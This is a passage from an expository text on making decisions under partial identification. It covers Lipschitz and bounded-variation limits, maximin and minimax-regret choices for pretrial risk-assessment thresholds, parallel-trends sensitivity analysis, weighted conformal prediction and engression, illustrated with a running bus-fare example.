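Ben-Michael and colleagues set the Lipschitz limits by multiplying the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighbouring numbers of points by a safety factor C of at least 1.

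| Assessment | Largest observed difference per point | Limit with C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a flag | 1.6 percentage points | 4.8 |
| With a flag | 43.3 percentage points | 130 |

The first limit is fairly strict. The second rules out almost nothing, since no effect can be larger than 100 percentage points. The second limit is so high because the estimated effect jumps between 5 and 6 points. The data are therefore informative about removing flags from people who had them, but provide almost no information about adding flags for people with fewer than 4 points.

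Unlike Khan and colleagues, they also allowed for sampling error, starting from 80% confidence intervals that cover all numbers of points at once. When Khan and colleagues applied an earlier version of this method to the yeast data, its ranges were 43% to 58% wider than those from their own method. They consider the extra width unnecessary for evaluating a given rule, but accept that it gives better guarantees when choosing a new one.

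#### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

To compare rules, Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a flag at 1 and the cost of a new violent offence at u. The value of a rule is then

u × (share of people with no new violent offence) − (share of people flagged)

The cost of a flag represents the detention it may lead to, including the harm to the person and the public expense. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the value of u is up to policymakers and the communities affected, so they report results for a range of values.

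For each possible threshold, they calculated the lowest value consistent with the data and the Lipschitz limits. They then chose the threshold with the highest of these values, which statisticians call the *maximin* criterion. The existing rule's value needs no extrapolation, because the trial data include its results. A new rule replaces the existing one only if its worst case is better than that value. If the assumptions are true, the chosen rule is therefore unlikely to be worse than the existing one.

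Removing a flag reduces the loss by 1 and adds at most u times the largest possible rise in the person's risk of a violent offence. In the worst case, removal is worthwhile only if that rise is smaller than 1/u, which is 20 percentage points when u = 5 and 7.7 points when u = 13.

When a violent offence was weighted up to 7 times as heavily as a flag, the method raised the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. This would remove 95% of the flags. The evidence for such a large change is that showing the judge the assessment had no meaningful effect on violent offences except among people with the maximum of 6 points. Yet for people with more than 4 points, it made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail. At 5 points, therefore, more people had to post bail without a matching fall in violent offences.

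#### Why the method kept the existing rule at high costs

With a safety factor of 3, the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 once a violent offence was weighted at least 13 times as heavily as a flag. The data and the range of possible effects had not changed, but the worst possible rise in violent offences now outweighed the certain benefit of fewer flags. This result is not evidence that the flag prevents violence, and Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make the existing rule desirable.

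The bus example shows how cautious maximin can be. Suppose the city believes that L could be as high as 30. At $3.00 it would then have 56 to 86 thousand trips and revenue of $168,000 to $258,000 a day. Under maximin, the city keeps the $2.00 fare because raising it could reduce revenue by $4,000 a day from the current $172,000. The city might give up $86,000 a day to avoid this small loss. An alternative criterion, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best decision is smallest. The shortfall is at most $4,000 if the city raises the fare and at most $86,000 if it does not, so under this criterion the city raises the fare.

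Ben-Michael and colleagues mention two alternatives to maximin, minimax regret and Bayesian methods, the latter of which give less weight to unlikely worst cases. They also prove a limit on how much worse maximin can perform than the best possible rule. The limit depends on the width of the range of outcomes for cases in which the best rule and the existing one disagree. Without overlap, this width need not shrink to zero, no matter how many cases the court collects.

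Ben-Michael and colleagues found similar results when they kept the threshold at 4 and changed the number of points for each risk factor. They assumed that each factor adds a fixed amount to the effect of the flag, whatever the person's other factors. At moderate costs, the new rule gave fewer points for violent convictions and for a violent current offence. At a cost ratio of 14 or more, it was identical to the existing rule. But a statistical test found some evidence that the factors interact, and when they allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, the measure of uncertainty roughly doubled and the method no longer recommended any change.

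The data supported no changes to the assessment's other two scores, for missing a court date and for committing any new offence. These scores have six levels each, and too few combinations of risk factors occur at several levels for the method to extrapolate. The main obstacle to changing the cash bail recommendation was a lack of cases. In one part of the table that produces this recommendation, where a change might have been possible, the trial had only three cases in which cash bail was recommended.

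#### Which cost ratio is realistic?

Much depends on whether a violent offence is 13 times as bad as a flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, in which half of the respondents said that being assaulted was as bad as spending between five days and six months in detention. If a flag always led to a month in detention, the ratio would be between 1/6 and 6, and the method would raise the threshold. But many flags lead to less detention than that, so the realistic ratio may be higher. When Ben-Michael and colleagues weighed violent offences against the judge's actual bail decisions instead of against the flags, the results were too uncertain to support any change.

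The trial also measured how one judge responded to flags under the existing rule. If the court removed 95% of the flags, the judge might take the remaining ones more seriously, or look more closely at people without one. The Lipschitz limits restrict how much the effect of an assessment can differ between people with 3 and 5 points, but not how much it can change for everyone once the judge learns of the new rule.

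## What if the relationship itself changes, but only by a limited amount?

The smoothness limits describe how ridership varies with the fare while everything else stays the same. But if a metro line opened in the month of the fare rise, fewer people would take the bus at any fare. Suppose the city assumes that such events will raise or lower the number of trips at a given fare by at most δ thousand a day. This assumption is called *bounded change*, or more usually *bounded variation* among economists. The limits on slope gave a range of 70 to 74 thousand trips at $3.00. With δ = 5, the range widens to 65 to 79 thousand.

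Revenue at the new fare would then be between $195,000 and $237,000 a day, above the current $172,000. Revenue cannot fall below today's level as long as δ is at most about 12.7.

However, this compares the future with today, and a metro would also take passengers from the buses if the city kept its $2.00 fare. If the metro takes the same number at both fares, $3.00 remains the better choice until the loss exceeds 38 thousand trips. If the changes at the two fares can go in opposite directions, $3.00 is certain to be better only if δ is below 7.6. The city therefore has to specify both how much each outcome could change and whether the outcomes would change together.

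### Limits across time, places and trends

Researchers who evaluate a policy afterwards have a similar problem, because they never observe what would have happened without it. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) used bounded variation to study laws that let US citizens carry handguns. Dozens of earlier studies had not agreed on how these laws affect crime.

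An invented example shows how researchers can disagree even when they use the same data. State A adopts such a law and State B does not. The table gives murders per 100,000 residents.

| | Year before the law | Year after the law |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 8 | 9 |
| State B | 10 | 12 |

To estimate the effect of the law, we need to know what state A's murder rate would have been without it. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe three common assumptions, which give three different answers here:

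- **Nothing changed over time.** State A's rate would have stayed at 8, so the law raised it by 1.
- **The states are alike.** State A's rate would have been 12, as in state B, so the law lowered it by 3.
- **Both states would have changed equally.** State A's rate would have risen by 2, to 10, so the law lowered it by 1. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* and the assumption behind it *parallel trends*.

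Manski and Pepper replace each equality with a limit. Let A₀ and B₀ be the two states' murder rates before the law, and A₁ and B₁ their rates afterwards if neither state had adopted it. Only A₁ is unknown. The three assumptions become

|A₁ − A₀| ≤ δ_time

|A₁ − B₁| ≤ δ_place

|(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)| ≤ δ_trend

An analyst can use any of these limits alone, or combine several by keeping only the values of A₁ that satisfy all of them.

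| Assumption | Limit δ | State A's rate without the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 6 to 10 | −1 to +3 |
| Place | 2.5 | 9.5 to 14.5 | −5.5 to −0.5 |
| Trend | 1.5 | 8.5 to 11.5 | −2.5 to +0.5 |
| All three | | 9.5 to 10 | −1 to −0.5 |

The combined range is much narrower than any of the others, and it shows that the law reduced murders. But if every range includes zero, so does their overlap, so combining limits can show the direction of an effect only if one of the limits shows it alone. Here the direction comes entirely from the assumption that the two states' rates would have differed by at most 2.5. An analyst who allowed a difference of 3 or more could not rule out that the law had no effect.

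The direction can also depend on which limit the analyst uses. If δ_time is below 1, the law must have raised the murder rate, but if δ_trend is below 1, the law must have lowered it. An analyst who sets both at 0.9 gets ranges for A₁ of 7.1 to 8.9 and 9.1 to 10.9, which don't overlap. Dominitz and Manski point out that at least one of the assumptions must then be false, though the data don't show which one. Because the analyst can always make the ranges overlap by raising a limit, an overlap is weak evidence that the limits are right.

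### Right-to-carry laws in three states

Manski and Pepper studied violent and property crimes in Virginia, which adopted a right-to-carry law during the study period, and in Maryland and Illinois, which did not. They measured the largest departure from parallel trends in the years before the law and used it to set limits for the years after.

In the invented example, suppose that the gap between the two states had never changed by more than 0.6 in a year before the law. Setting δ_trend = 0.6 then implies that the law lowered the murder rate by between 0.4 and 1.6. If the gap had once changed by 1.4, the law could have done anything from lowering the rate by 2.4 to raising it by 0.4. Adding earlier years to the record can raise the largest change but not lower it, so one year with a large change, even long before the law, can make the direction of the effect uncertain.

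Under the assumptions Manski and Pepper considered most worthwhile, right-to-carry laws increased some crimes and decreased others, and for some crimes the effect varied over time. This may help explain why studies that looked for one overall effect disagreed. But the findings depend on the chosen limits, and allowing crime trends to diverge more than they did before the law would give fewer definite answers.

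### Limits based on earlier deviations

Manski and Pepper had crime figures for whole states, so they did not need to allow for sampling error. Most studies use samples, so the trends before a policy are also uncertain. Researchers commonly test whether the treated and untreated groups moved in parallel before the policy and, if the test finds no difference, assume they would have continued to do so without it. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, warn that these tests often miss deviations large enough to matter. Rambachan and Roth instead use how far the trends diverged before the policy to judge how far they could diverge after it, and calculate confidence intervals that include both this uncertainty and sampling error.

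Let d_t be the gap between the two groups in year t that would have existed without the policy, measured relative to the gap in the last year before it. Under parallel trends, d_t stays at zero. Rambachan and Roth's first alternative limits each later change in the gap to a multiple M̄ of the largest earlier one:

|d_{t+1} − d_t| ≤ M̄ × (largest yearly change in the gap before the policy)

Setting M̄ = 0 assumes that trends are exactly parallel after the policy, while M̄ = 1 allows them to diverge in any later year by at most as much as they did in the worst earlier year. Rambachan and Roth recommend this limit when the main concern is sudden shocks, such as a recession that affects one industry more than another.

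If the concern is instead a gradual trend, such as a long-run change in the labour supply, they limit how much its slope can change from one year to the next:

|(d_{t+1} − d_t) − (d_t − d_{t−1})| ≤ M

With M = 0, the earlier trend continues in a straight line. M resembles the limit on curvature that Pfister and Bühlmann use, with time as the input.

Suppose the gap grew by 1 each year before the policy. For each limit, the table shows how much further the gap could have grown without the policy.

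| Years after the policy | M̄ = 1 | M = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 5 | −5 to 5 | 2 to 8 |

The limit on slope gives a narrower range at first because it requires the trend to continue for a while. But that range widens roughly with the square of time, and after ten years it would be wider than the range from the other limit.

A study can report its result for many values of M̄ or M. The *breakdown value* is the value at which its conclusion stops holding. In the bus example, the conclusion that revenue would not fall below today's level had a breakdown value of about 12.7 thousand trips for δ.

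#### A tax cut for French restaurants

In July 2009, France cut its value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%. Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni compared restaurants with other service firms whose tax had not changed, and found that the cut raised restaurants' profits substantially. But the two groups' profits had already diverged between 2006 and 2007, which casts doubt on the assumption that they would have followed parallel trends without the cut.

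In Rambachan and Roth's reanalysis of the data, with M̄ = 1, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on profits in 2009 is 0.07 to 0.31 in logarithms, or an increase of about 7% to 36%. The breakdown value is about 2, so the conclusion that the tax cut raised profits in 2009 holds unless something else changed the gap by more than about twice as much as in any earlier year. Rambachan and Roth think it plausible that restaurants faced larger shocks in 2009 than before, because France had a large recession that year.

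The interval for the average effect over the four years after the cut already includes zero at M̄ = 1. The limit applies to each year's change, so the permitted gap grows to twice the first year's after two years and four times after four, and averages 2.5 times over the four years. The data therefore support a conclusion about the tax cut's immediate effect much better than one about its lasting effect.

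#### Bargaining laws for teachers

A second application shows how a limit on slope can change the direction of an estimate. Many US states passed laws requiring school districts to negotiate with teachers' unions. The economists Lovenheim and Willen studied whether these laws affected students' employment as adults by comparing people who had attended school before and after the laws in different states. They were mainly worried about slow trends that differed between states, so Rambachan and Roth limited the change in slope.

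For people who turned 18 fifteen years after a law, the original estimates show lower employment among both men and women. But women's employment had already been falling relative to other states in the states that passed the laws. Setting M = 0 assumes that this trend would have continued in a straight line without the law. Women's employment would then have been even lower than it was, so the estimated effect of the law on women is positive. The estimated effect on men remains negative.

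For both sexes, the confidence interval begins to include zero when the limit, M, reaches about 0.01 percentage points. An analyst who uses the same limit for both must therefore either explain why the laws reduced men's employment and increased women's, or accept that the data don't rule out zero effect for either.

To judge whether 0.01 is large, Rambachan and Roth convert it into a change in teaching quality. Earlier research found that a teacher who is one standard deviation better raises pupils' adult employment by 0.4 percentage points. An M of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a yearly change in the trend equal to one-fortieth of a standard deviation of teacher quality. Each change is small, but over 15 years they can add up to more than a percentage point of employment, because each one affects all the years that follow.

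#### What a breakdown value can be compared with

Some recent findings have much lower breakdown values. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how AI search at Google affected activity on the discussion site Reddit. The breakdown value was 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting, so a later divergence only a third as large as the biggest earlier one could account for the apparent effect on comments.

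A high breakdown value does not mean that a conclusion is likely, because the value is not a probability. Researchers have to compare it with what else happened at the time, as in the French recession. It also depends on which earlier year had the largest deviation. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method to let researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others. They could then give little weight to an old disruption that is unlikely to recur, although the choice of weights also affects the result.

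### Can the limit be learned from data?

The city could set δ from its own records. If trips at a constant fare of $2.00 have never changed by more than 5 thousand from one year to the next, it might assume that trips at that fare would change by no more than this in the year of the fare rise. This corresponds to M̄ = 1, which means that the future disturbance is no larger than the largest past one. That kind of assumption failed for French electricity demand in 2020, when the standard model's average error more than tripled in the first month of lockdown.

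More records of the same kind don't solve this problem, just as polling more people doesn't reveal the views of those who never reply. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that only an assumption or a different type of data can fill such gaps. The city could get such data by charging $3.00 on one route for a month. It would still need a limit on how much the response on that route could differ from responses elsewhere, but that limit might be easier to defend.

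#### A gradual cut-off

A fixed limit also treats a change of 4.9 thousand trips as possible and one of 5.1 thousand as impossible. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possible outcome a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. One way to use them is to multiply the shortfall in each case by that case's degree of membership, then apply minimax regret.

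For example, the city might give full membership, a weight of 1, to shifts of up to 5 thousand trips from the original range of 70 to 74 thousand, and a weight of 0.3 to shifts of 5 to 20 thousand. At worst, the higher fare would attract 50 thousand trips and bring in $22,000 a day less than current revenue, which counts as a loss of $6,600 at a weight of 0.3. Keeping the old fare could miss out on $65,000 a day in a case with full membership. This is the larger weighted loss, so the city raises the fare. The weights make the decision less sensitive to the exact cut-off, but the city still has to choose them by judgement.

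#### Evidence from repeated experiments

It would be useful if the changes forecasters can observe predicted the size of those they can't. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) looked for such a pattern in two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

For each pair of sites, they treated the outcomes at one site as known and tried to predict the result at the other from its participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The usual approach adjusts for differences in these characteristics and assumes that people with the same characteristics respond in the same way everywhere, so it allows for covariate shift but not for mechanism change. The resulting 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result too rarely, and in some cases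 they did worse than intervals with no adjustment.

Jin and colleagues then compared the size of the two kinds of change. They measured covariate shift by dividing the difference in each characteristic's average by its standard deviation, and combining the results:

covariate shift = √(average over characteristics of (difference in means)² / variance)

Suppose average age differs by 5 years between two sites, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the share of women is 50% at one site and 60% at the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised differences are 0.5 and 0.2, and the combined measure is √((0.25 + 0.04)/2) = 0.38.

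They measured mechanism change similarly, dividing the difference in results that the characteristics don't explain by the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome. In most comparisons, this was smaller than the covariate shift. If the pattern held for two cities' bus passengers, we could set δ directly from a covariate shift of 0.38. If monthly trips had a standard deviation of 10 among people with the same characteristics, the unexplained difference between the cities would usually be at most 3.8 trips per person.

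Prediction intervals based on this rule contained the results about as often as they should, and were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst possible change. The standardisation was essential, because the other measures Jin and colleagues tried either failed to show the pattern or gave much wider intervals.

Their explanation is that sites differ in many small, random ways that affect observed and unobserved characteristics alike. These differences affect all of the variation in a characteristic such as age. But part of the variation in an experiment's outcome comes from the random assignment of treatments, which the researchers control and keep the same at every site, so the standardised change in the outcome tends to be smaller than the change in the characteristics.

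Policy changes are rarely random in this way. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, where researchers tried to keep everything the same, and warn that the pattern may fail if one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. A policy can also change behaviour without changing any recorded characteristic. The French lockdown did not affect the calendar or the weather, so a forecaster who applied Jin and colleagues' rule to those inputs would have predicted almost no mechanism change.

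### Prediction intervals for a new policy

If the mechanism stays the same, a forecaster can correct prediction intervals for a new policy before observing any outcomes under it. Conformal methods set an interval's width from errors on held-out data and normally require new cases to resemble old ones.

Suppose 90% of days in the bus city are quiet, and on these days the forecast is never wrong by more than 3,000 trips. The other 10% have matches or festivals, and the errors are spread evenly between 3,000 and 8,000. An interval of ±3,000 around the forecast therefore contains the actual number of trips on 90% of days. If a new policy puts events on half of all days, the interval will contain it on only 50% of days, even if each type of day remains as predictable as before.

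The solution is to weight the held-out errors, much as off-policy evaluation weights recorded cases:

w(x) = P′(x) / P(x)

The weight is how common an input is under the new policy relative to the old one. Event days rise from 10% to 50% of all days, so each event day gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each quiet day gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted errors give an interval of ±7 thousand, which covers all the quiet days and four-fifths of the event days, or 90% of days under the new policy.

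Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this method on a robot arm in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, where a policy is a rule for choosing movements. A fixed model predicted what the camera would record after each movement, and its errors were larger for larger movements. Mittal and Gupta increased the share of large movements in several steps. The table shows how often intervals with a 90% target contained the actual result when the share of large movements was highest.

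| Weights | Intervals containing the outcome (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| True ratio | 91.0 |
| Estimated ratio | 90.9 |
| Estimated ratio, capped at 5 | 83.8 |

To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell inputs under the old policy from inputs under the new one, which requires no outcomes from the new policy. They also proved that error in the estimated ratio can lower coverage below the target by at most the *total variation distance* between the actual new distribution and the one the estimated weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Here it was 0.9 percentage points, so coverage was certain to be at least 89.1%.

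Weighting also makes the data less informative. Under the strongest shift, the 500 held-out cases carried only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones, because a few cases with large movements received most of the weight. Capping the weights reduces this loss, but it lowered coverage by about seven percentage points. Like off-policy evaluation, the method requires overlap, so it can't provide an interval for the first $3.00 fare.

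Mittal and Gupta's guarantee applies only if each input has the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. Their experiment met this condition by design, because they drew the old and new cases from the same 192 recorded movements in different proportions. It therefore confirms that the weighting works when the condition holds, but provides no evidence about how often policy changes meet it.

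In the bus city, residents might lose interest in events once they happen every other day. If each event day then has 5 thousand fewer trips than it would have had before, intervals of ±7 thousand could contain the actual number of trips much less than 90% of the time. The classifier would not detect this change, because it compares only the inputs, and the share of event days is what the city planned.

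A limit on the change can restore the guarantee. Suppose no day's trips differ by more than δ from what they would have been under the old mechanism. Then no forecast error can grow by more than δ, so widening the interval by δ on each side keeps coverage at 90% or more. With δ = 5 thousand, the city's interval becomes ±12 thousand. The limit has to apply to every day, because an average change of 5 thousand could include some days with no change and others with a change of 20 thousand.

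## What do assumptions about the noise add?

The ranges for trips at $3.00 have so far been based on only one number for each fare the city has charged. But the number of trips also varies from day to day, and under some assumptions this variation, or *noise*, contains information about how many trips people would take at fares the city hasn't tried.

Most regression models add the noise at the end:

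Y = g(X) + η

Here X is the fare, Y the number of trips, g an unknown curve and η the random variation. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, call this a *post-additive noise model*. They propose a *pre-additive noise model*, in which the noise changes the input before the curve applies:

Y = g(X + η)

This would describe the buses if passengers reacted to fine weather, which makes cycling more attractive, just as they react to a higher fare.

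### What quiet days at $2.00 show about $3.00

Suppose a third of days are rainy, a third ordinary and a third fine. On fine days, passengers behave as if the fare were $1.00 higher, and on rainy days as if it were $1.00 lower. The three original counts are for ordinary days. The table gives trips in thousands.

| Fare | Rainy days | Ordinary days | Fine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 122 | 100 | 86 |
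| $1.50 | 110 | 92 | 82 |
| $2.00 | 100 | 86 | 40 |

The city can use these numbers without any weather records. If trips always fall as the fare rises, the quietest third of days at each fare must be the ones with fine weather. At $1.00, those days have 86 thousand trips, the same as an ordinary day at $2.00, so fine weather has the same effect as raising the fare by $1.00. The city can therefore expect 82 thousand trips on an ordinary day at $2.50, as on the quietest days at $1.50, and 40 thousand at $3.00, as on the quietest days at $2.00.

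This is the earlier case in which passengers switch to cycling above $2.50, which the counts for ordinary days could not reveal.

Now suppose that the noise is post-additive, and fine weather reduces ridership by 14 thousand trips at any fare. The quietest days at $2.00 have 72 thousand trips. The city can learn from these days how weather affects ridership, but an ordinary day at $3.00 could still have anything from 0 to 86 thousand trips.

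The forecast of 40 thousand is reliable only if a change in the weather can stand in for a change in the fare. The records partly support this assumption, since ridership on rainy days at $2.00 matches ridership on ordinary days at $1.00. But if the fine days at $2.00 happened to fall in the school holidays, they would be quiet for a reason unrelated to fares, and the city would wrongly expect a collapse in ridership.

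### How engression learns a distribution

A model that predicts only the average at each fare discards the differences between quiet and busy days. Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, instead fits the whole distribution of outcomes. A neural network receives an input x and a random number ε, and returns a simulated outcome g(x, ε). Training minimises the *energy loss*, which is based on a standard measure called the energy score:

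E[ |Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)| ]

E is the average over the data and the random numbers, and ε and ε′ are two independent draws. The first term penalises simulated outcomes far from the observed one, and the second rewards variety among them. Without the second term, the network would learn to return the median every time.

Suppose half of the days at some fare have 80 thousand trips and half have 92 thousand. A network that always returns 86 is wrong by 6 each time, so its loss is 6. A network that returns 80 and 92 equally often is also wrong by 6 on average. But two of its draws differ by 6 on average, and the loss subtracts half of that difference, so its loss is 6 − 3 = 3. The expected loss is lowest only when the simulated distribution matches the true one.

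To extrapolate, the network also needs the pre-additive form g(x + h(ε)), where h converts the random number into noise. Shen and Meinshausen allow an extra term linear in x. They show that the form and the loss are both needed, because a pre-additive model fitted only to the mean or median can still take any monotone shape outside the support, and so can a post-additive model fitted to the whole distribution.

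### How far the guarantee reaches

Shen and Meinshausen's main theorem covers smooth, strictly monotone curves with noise that has no upper or lower limit. If two pre-additive models give the same distributions on the support, they also agree everywhere else, but two post-additive models that match on the support can differ by any amount just outside it, because a monotone curve can be arbitrarily steep. Post-additive models can extrapolate only if the curve belongs to a class, such as straight lines, in which the values on the support determine the whole curve.

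Real noise is limited. If it never exceeds η_max, engression recovers the curve up to

x_max + η_max

where x_max is the highest input in the data. For the buses this is $2.00 + $1.00 = $3.00. Noise usually makes estimation harder, but here more of it extends the range of reliable prediction.

Smaller noise can still narrow a range based on a Lipschitz constraint. With monotonicity and a limit of 20 thousand trips per dollar, the range at $3.00 was 20 thousand trips wide. If the noise were worth up to 50 cents, engression would recover the curve up to $2.50, and the range for an ordinary day at $3.00 would be 10 thousand trips wide.

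Averages are harder to predict than medians. The average at $3.00 includes fine days, when passengers would behave as if the fare were $4.00, and no record shows how they behave at that fare. The city can therefore forecast an ordinary day at $3.00 but not the average over all days.

Shen and Meinshausen also analysed post-additive noise. When the true curve is quadratic and there are data at only two input values, engression converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those values as the data accumulate. For fares of $1.50 and $2.00, such a line gives 74 thousand trips at $3.00. The line is a reasonable fallback, but it differs from the true curve, and more data at the same two fares would not correct the error.

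### Tests outside the training range

In simulations with four kinds of curve, Shen and Meinshausen trained networks on inputs up to 2, with noise that rarely exceeded 2. Engression's median predictions were almost exact for inputs up to about 4, as the theory implies. Ordinary regression with the same networks became inaccurate as soon as inputs exceeded the training range.

They then built 59 prediction tasks from real data in fields such as climate science, ecology and public health, each with one input and one outcome. They split each dataset in ten ways, which gave 590 comparisons. In each split, the test inputs were either all above or all below the training inputs. They chose the neural networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method.

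| Method | More than 10% above the best (% of comparisons) | More than double the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28 | 3 |
| Neural network, trained on absolute error | 44 | 9 |
| Neural network, trained on squared error | 56 | 25 |
| Linear regression | 54 | 11 |
| Linear quantile regression | 61 | 13 |
| Quantile regression forest | 83 | 28 |

Engression was rarely far behind the best method, and it must have done well in many cases where its assumption of pre-additive noise was false. Almost every pair of variables appeared in both directions, with each predicting the other, and unless the relationship is linear, the pre-additive model can't be exactly right both ways. Engression's success therefore doesn't show that real noise is usually pre-additive. The tests also include no policy change. Each one splits a single dataset by the size of the input, so they show how well engression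 predicts for new inputs but not after the mechanism changes.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) found that plain engression predicts poorly for new combinations of familiar inputs, such as the earlier example of snow on a day with a $2.00 fare. The paper extends engression by giving each input its own curve and adding a shared pre-additive term for the interactions. The extended method successfully predicted unseen combinations in simulations and in real data, including tests of drug combinations. The paper also notes that neither its software nor the original engression software enforces all the assumptions in the theory, so the guarantees don't automatically apply to a fitted network.

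Post-additive noise is less of a problem under other assumptions about the curve. *Progression* (2024) converts the input and the outcome to a common scale and assumes that their relationship on it is almost a straight line for very large inputs. This works for many models with post-additive noise, and the curve doesn't have to be monotone everywhere. But the method has to estimate how often very large inputs occur, which makes little sense for three fares chosen by a city.

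### How to tell which noise model holds

Post-additive noise moves observations up or down by the same amounts at every input, so the scatter around the curve has the same size and shape everywhere. Pre-additive noise moves them sideways, so the vertical scatter is wider where the curve is steeper. In the bus table, the gap between rainy and fine days is 28 thousand trips at $1.50 and 60 thousand at $2.00. If the weather was similar at all fares, this difference rules out post-additive noise.

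Another check is to look for a transformation of the outcome that makes the relationship a straight line with even scatter. If the pre-additive model holds without the extra linear term, one must exist, because

g⁻¹(Y) = X + η

So if taking the logarithm of sales has this effect, the analyst has some evidence for pre-additive noise. Shen and Meinshausen note that such transformations are common in practice, which suggests that the model fits many datasets.

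Neither check is conclusive. Scatter can vary for reasons that fit neither model, such as the city having charged $2.00 mainly in months with unusual weather. Both kinds of noise can also occur together, as when ticket machines miscount passengers whose behaviour already varies with the weather. Shen and Meinshausen give an example in which extrapolation is still possible with both, but do not resolve the general case. If the curve is straight over the range the noise covers, the two models look identical, and the data contain no information about a bend further out.

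### What would have happened in a single case?

Noise also matters for questions about the past. Suppose that last Tuesday the fare was $2.00 and there were 40 thousand trips. How many would there have been at $1.00? The computer scientist Judea Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, which Baptista, Bloem-Reddy and Hosseini (2026), in *Transport for Conditional Sampling*, describe as abduct, act and predict:

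1. Infer the noise. At $2.00, only fine weather leads to 40 thousand trips, so η was $1.00.
2. Change the policy by setting the fare to $1.00.
3. Recompute the outcome with the same noise, which gives g($1.00 + $1.00) = 86 thousand trips.

The average at a $1.00 fare is about 103 thousand, but that would be a poor estimate for last Tuesday because the weather was fine.

The calculation requires a model of how noise affects outcomes under each policy, and data on averages can't provide one. Suppose monthly earnings in a town are spread evenly between $1,000 and $3,000. In a randomised trial of a training programme, participants' earnings are spread evenly between $1,500 and $3,500, so the programme raises average earnings by $500. What would a person who earned $2,800 without the programme have earned with it?

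Let U stand for everything else that affects a person's earnings, spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000. Two models fit the trial perfectly:

| | Earnings without the programme | Earnings with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,000 + U | 2,500 + U |
| Model B | 2,000 + U | 2,500 − U |

Both models imply that this person's U is 800. Model A predicts that the person would have earned $3,300 with the programme, and model B predicts $1,700. In model B, the traits that help people in their current jobs hurt them in the jobs the programme leads to.

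A larger trial would not help, because both models imply the same distribution of earnings in each group. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, give a simpler pair, Y = U and Y = sgn(X) · U, where sgn(X) is 1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. If U is normally distributed around zero, the two functions produce the same distribution of data. But for a case with X = 1 and outcome y, changing X to −1 gives y under the first function and −y under the second.

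### Why an outcome that rises with the noise settles it

Model B is impossible if the outcome must increase with U under every policy. A person's rank in earnings is then always the same as their rank in U, so it can't change when the policy does. This is *rank preservation*, and it gives a unique answer:

y′ = F_new⁻¹(F_old(y))

F_old(y) is the share of people who earn y or less under the old policy, and F_new⁻¹ converts that share into earnings under the new one. Without the programme, a person who earns $2,800 earns more than 90% of people. The same rank with the programme corresponds to earnings of $3,300, as in model A. *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) credits the two-treatment version of this result to Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997).

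This assumption is separate from monotonicity in the policy input. A programme that lowered everyone's earnings by $500 would preserve ranks, while one that raised everyone's earnings, but by very different amounts, might change them.

The formula also requires the distribution of outcomes under the new policy. If nobody has tried the policy, the analyst has to forecast that distribution first, perhaps with engression. A pre-additive model with a monotone curve already preserves ranks, as long as any extra term is linear in the policy input.

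Outcomes with only a few possible values cause a further problem, because many people share the same rank. According to *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026), rank preservation applies only to continuous outcomes, though weaker versions exist for others. Suppose 60% of people have a job without the programme and 70% have one with it. If the programme never puts anyone out of work, 10 of every 40 people who are jobless without it would have a job with it. Each jobless person can then be given a 25% chance of having a job under the programme, but we can't identify which people would benefit.

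### Can anyone check that ranks stay the same?

Baptista and colleagues note that monotonicity in the noise is not inherently causal, and that researchers commonly assume it for practical reasons, such as getting a unique answer. They also mention critics who consider assumptions about unobserved alternatives unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific.

Some of these assumptions have testable consequences. In the training example, suppose the trial also recorded what people earned the year before. If past earnings reflect U, model A implies that people with high past earnings do relatively well in both groups. Model B implies that they do relatively well without the programme but relatively badly with it. Data from the trial could therefore be used to reject one of the models.

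Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, turn this idea into a general test. They use a proposed model to infer each person's noise, then check whether people with the same background characteristics have the same distribution of noise under every policy. These characteristics must be related to the noise but have no direct effect on the outcome. The test can detect a larger number of wrong models when the distribution of noise varies more with these characteristics.

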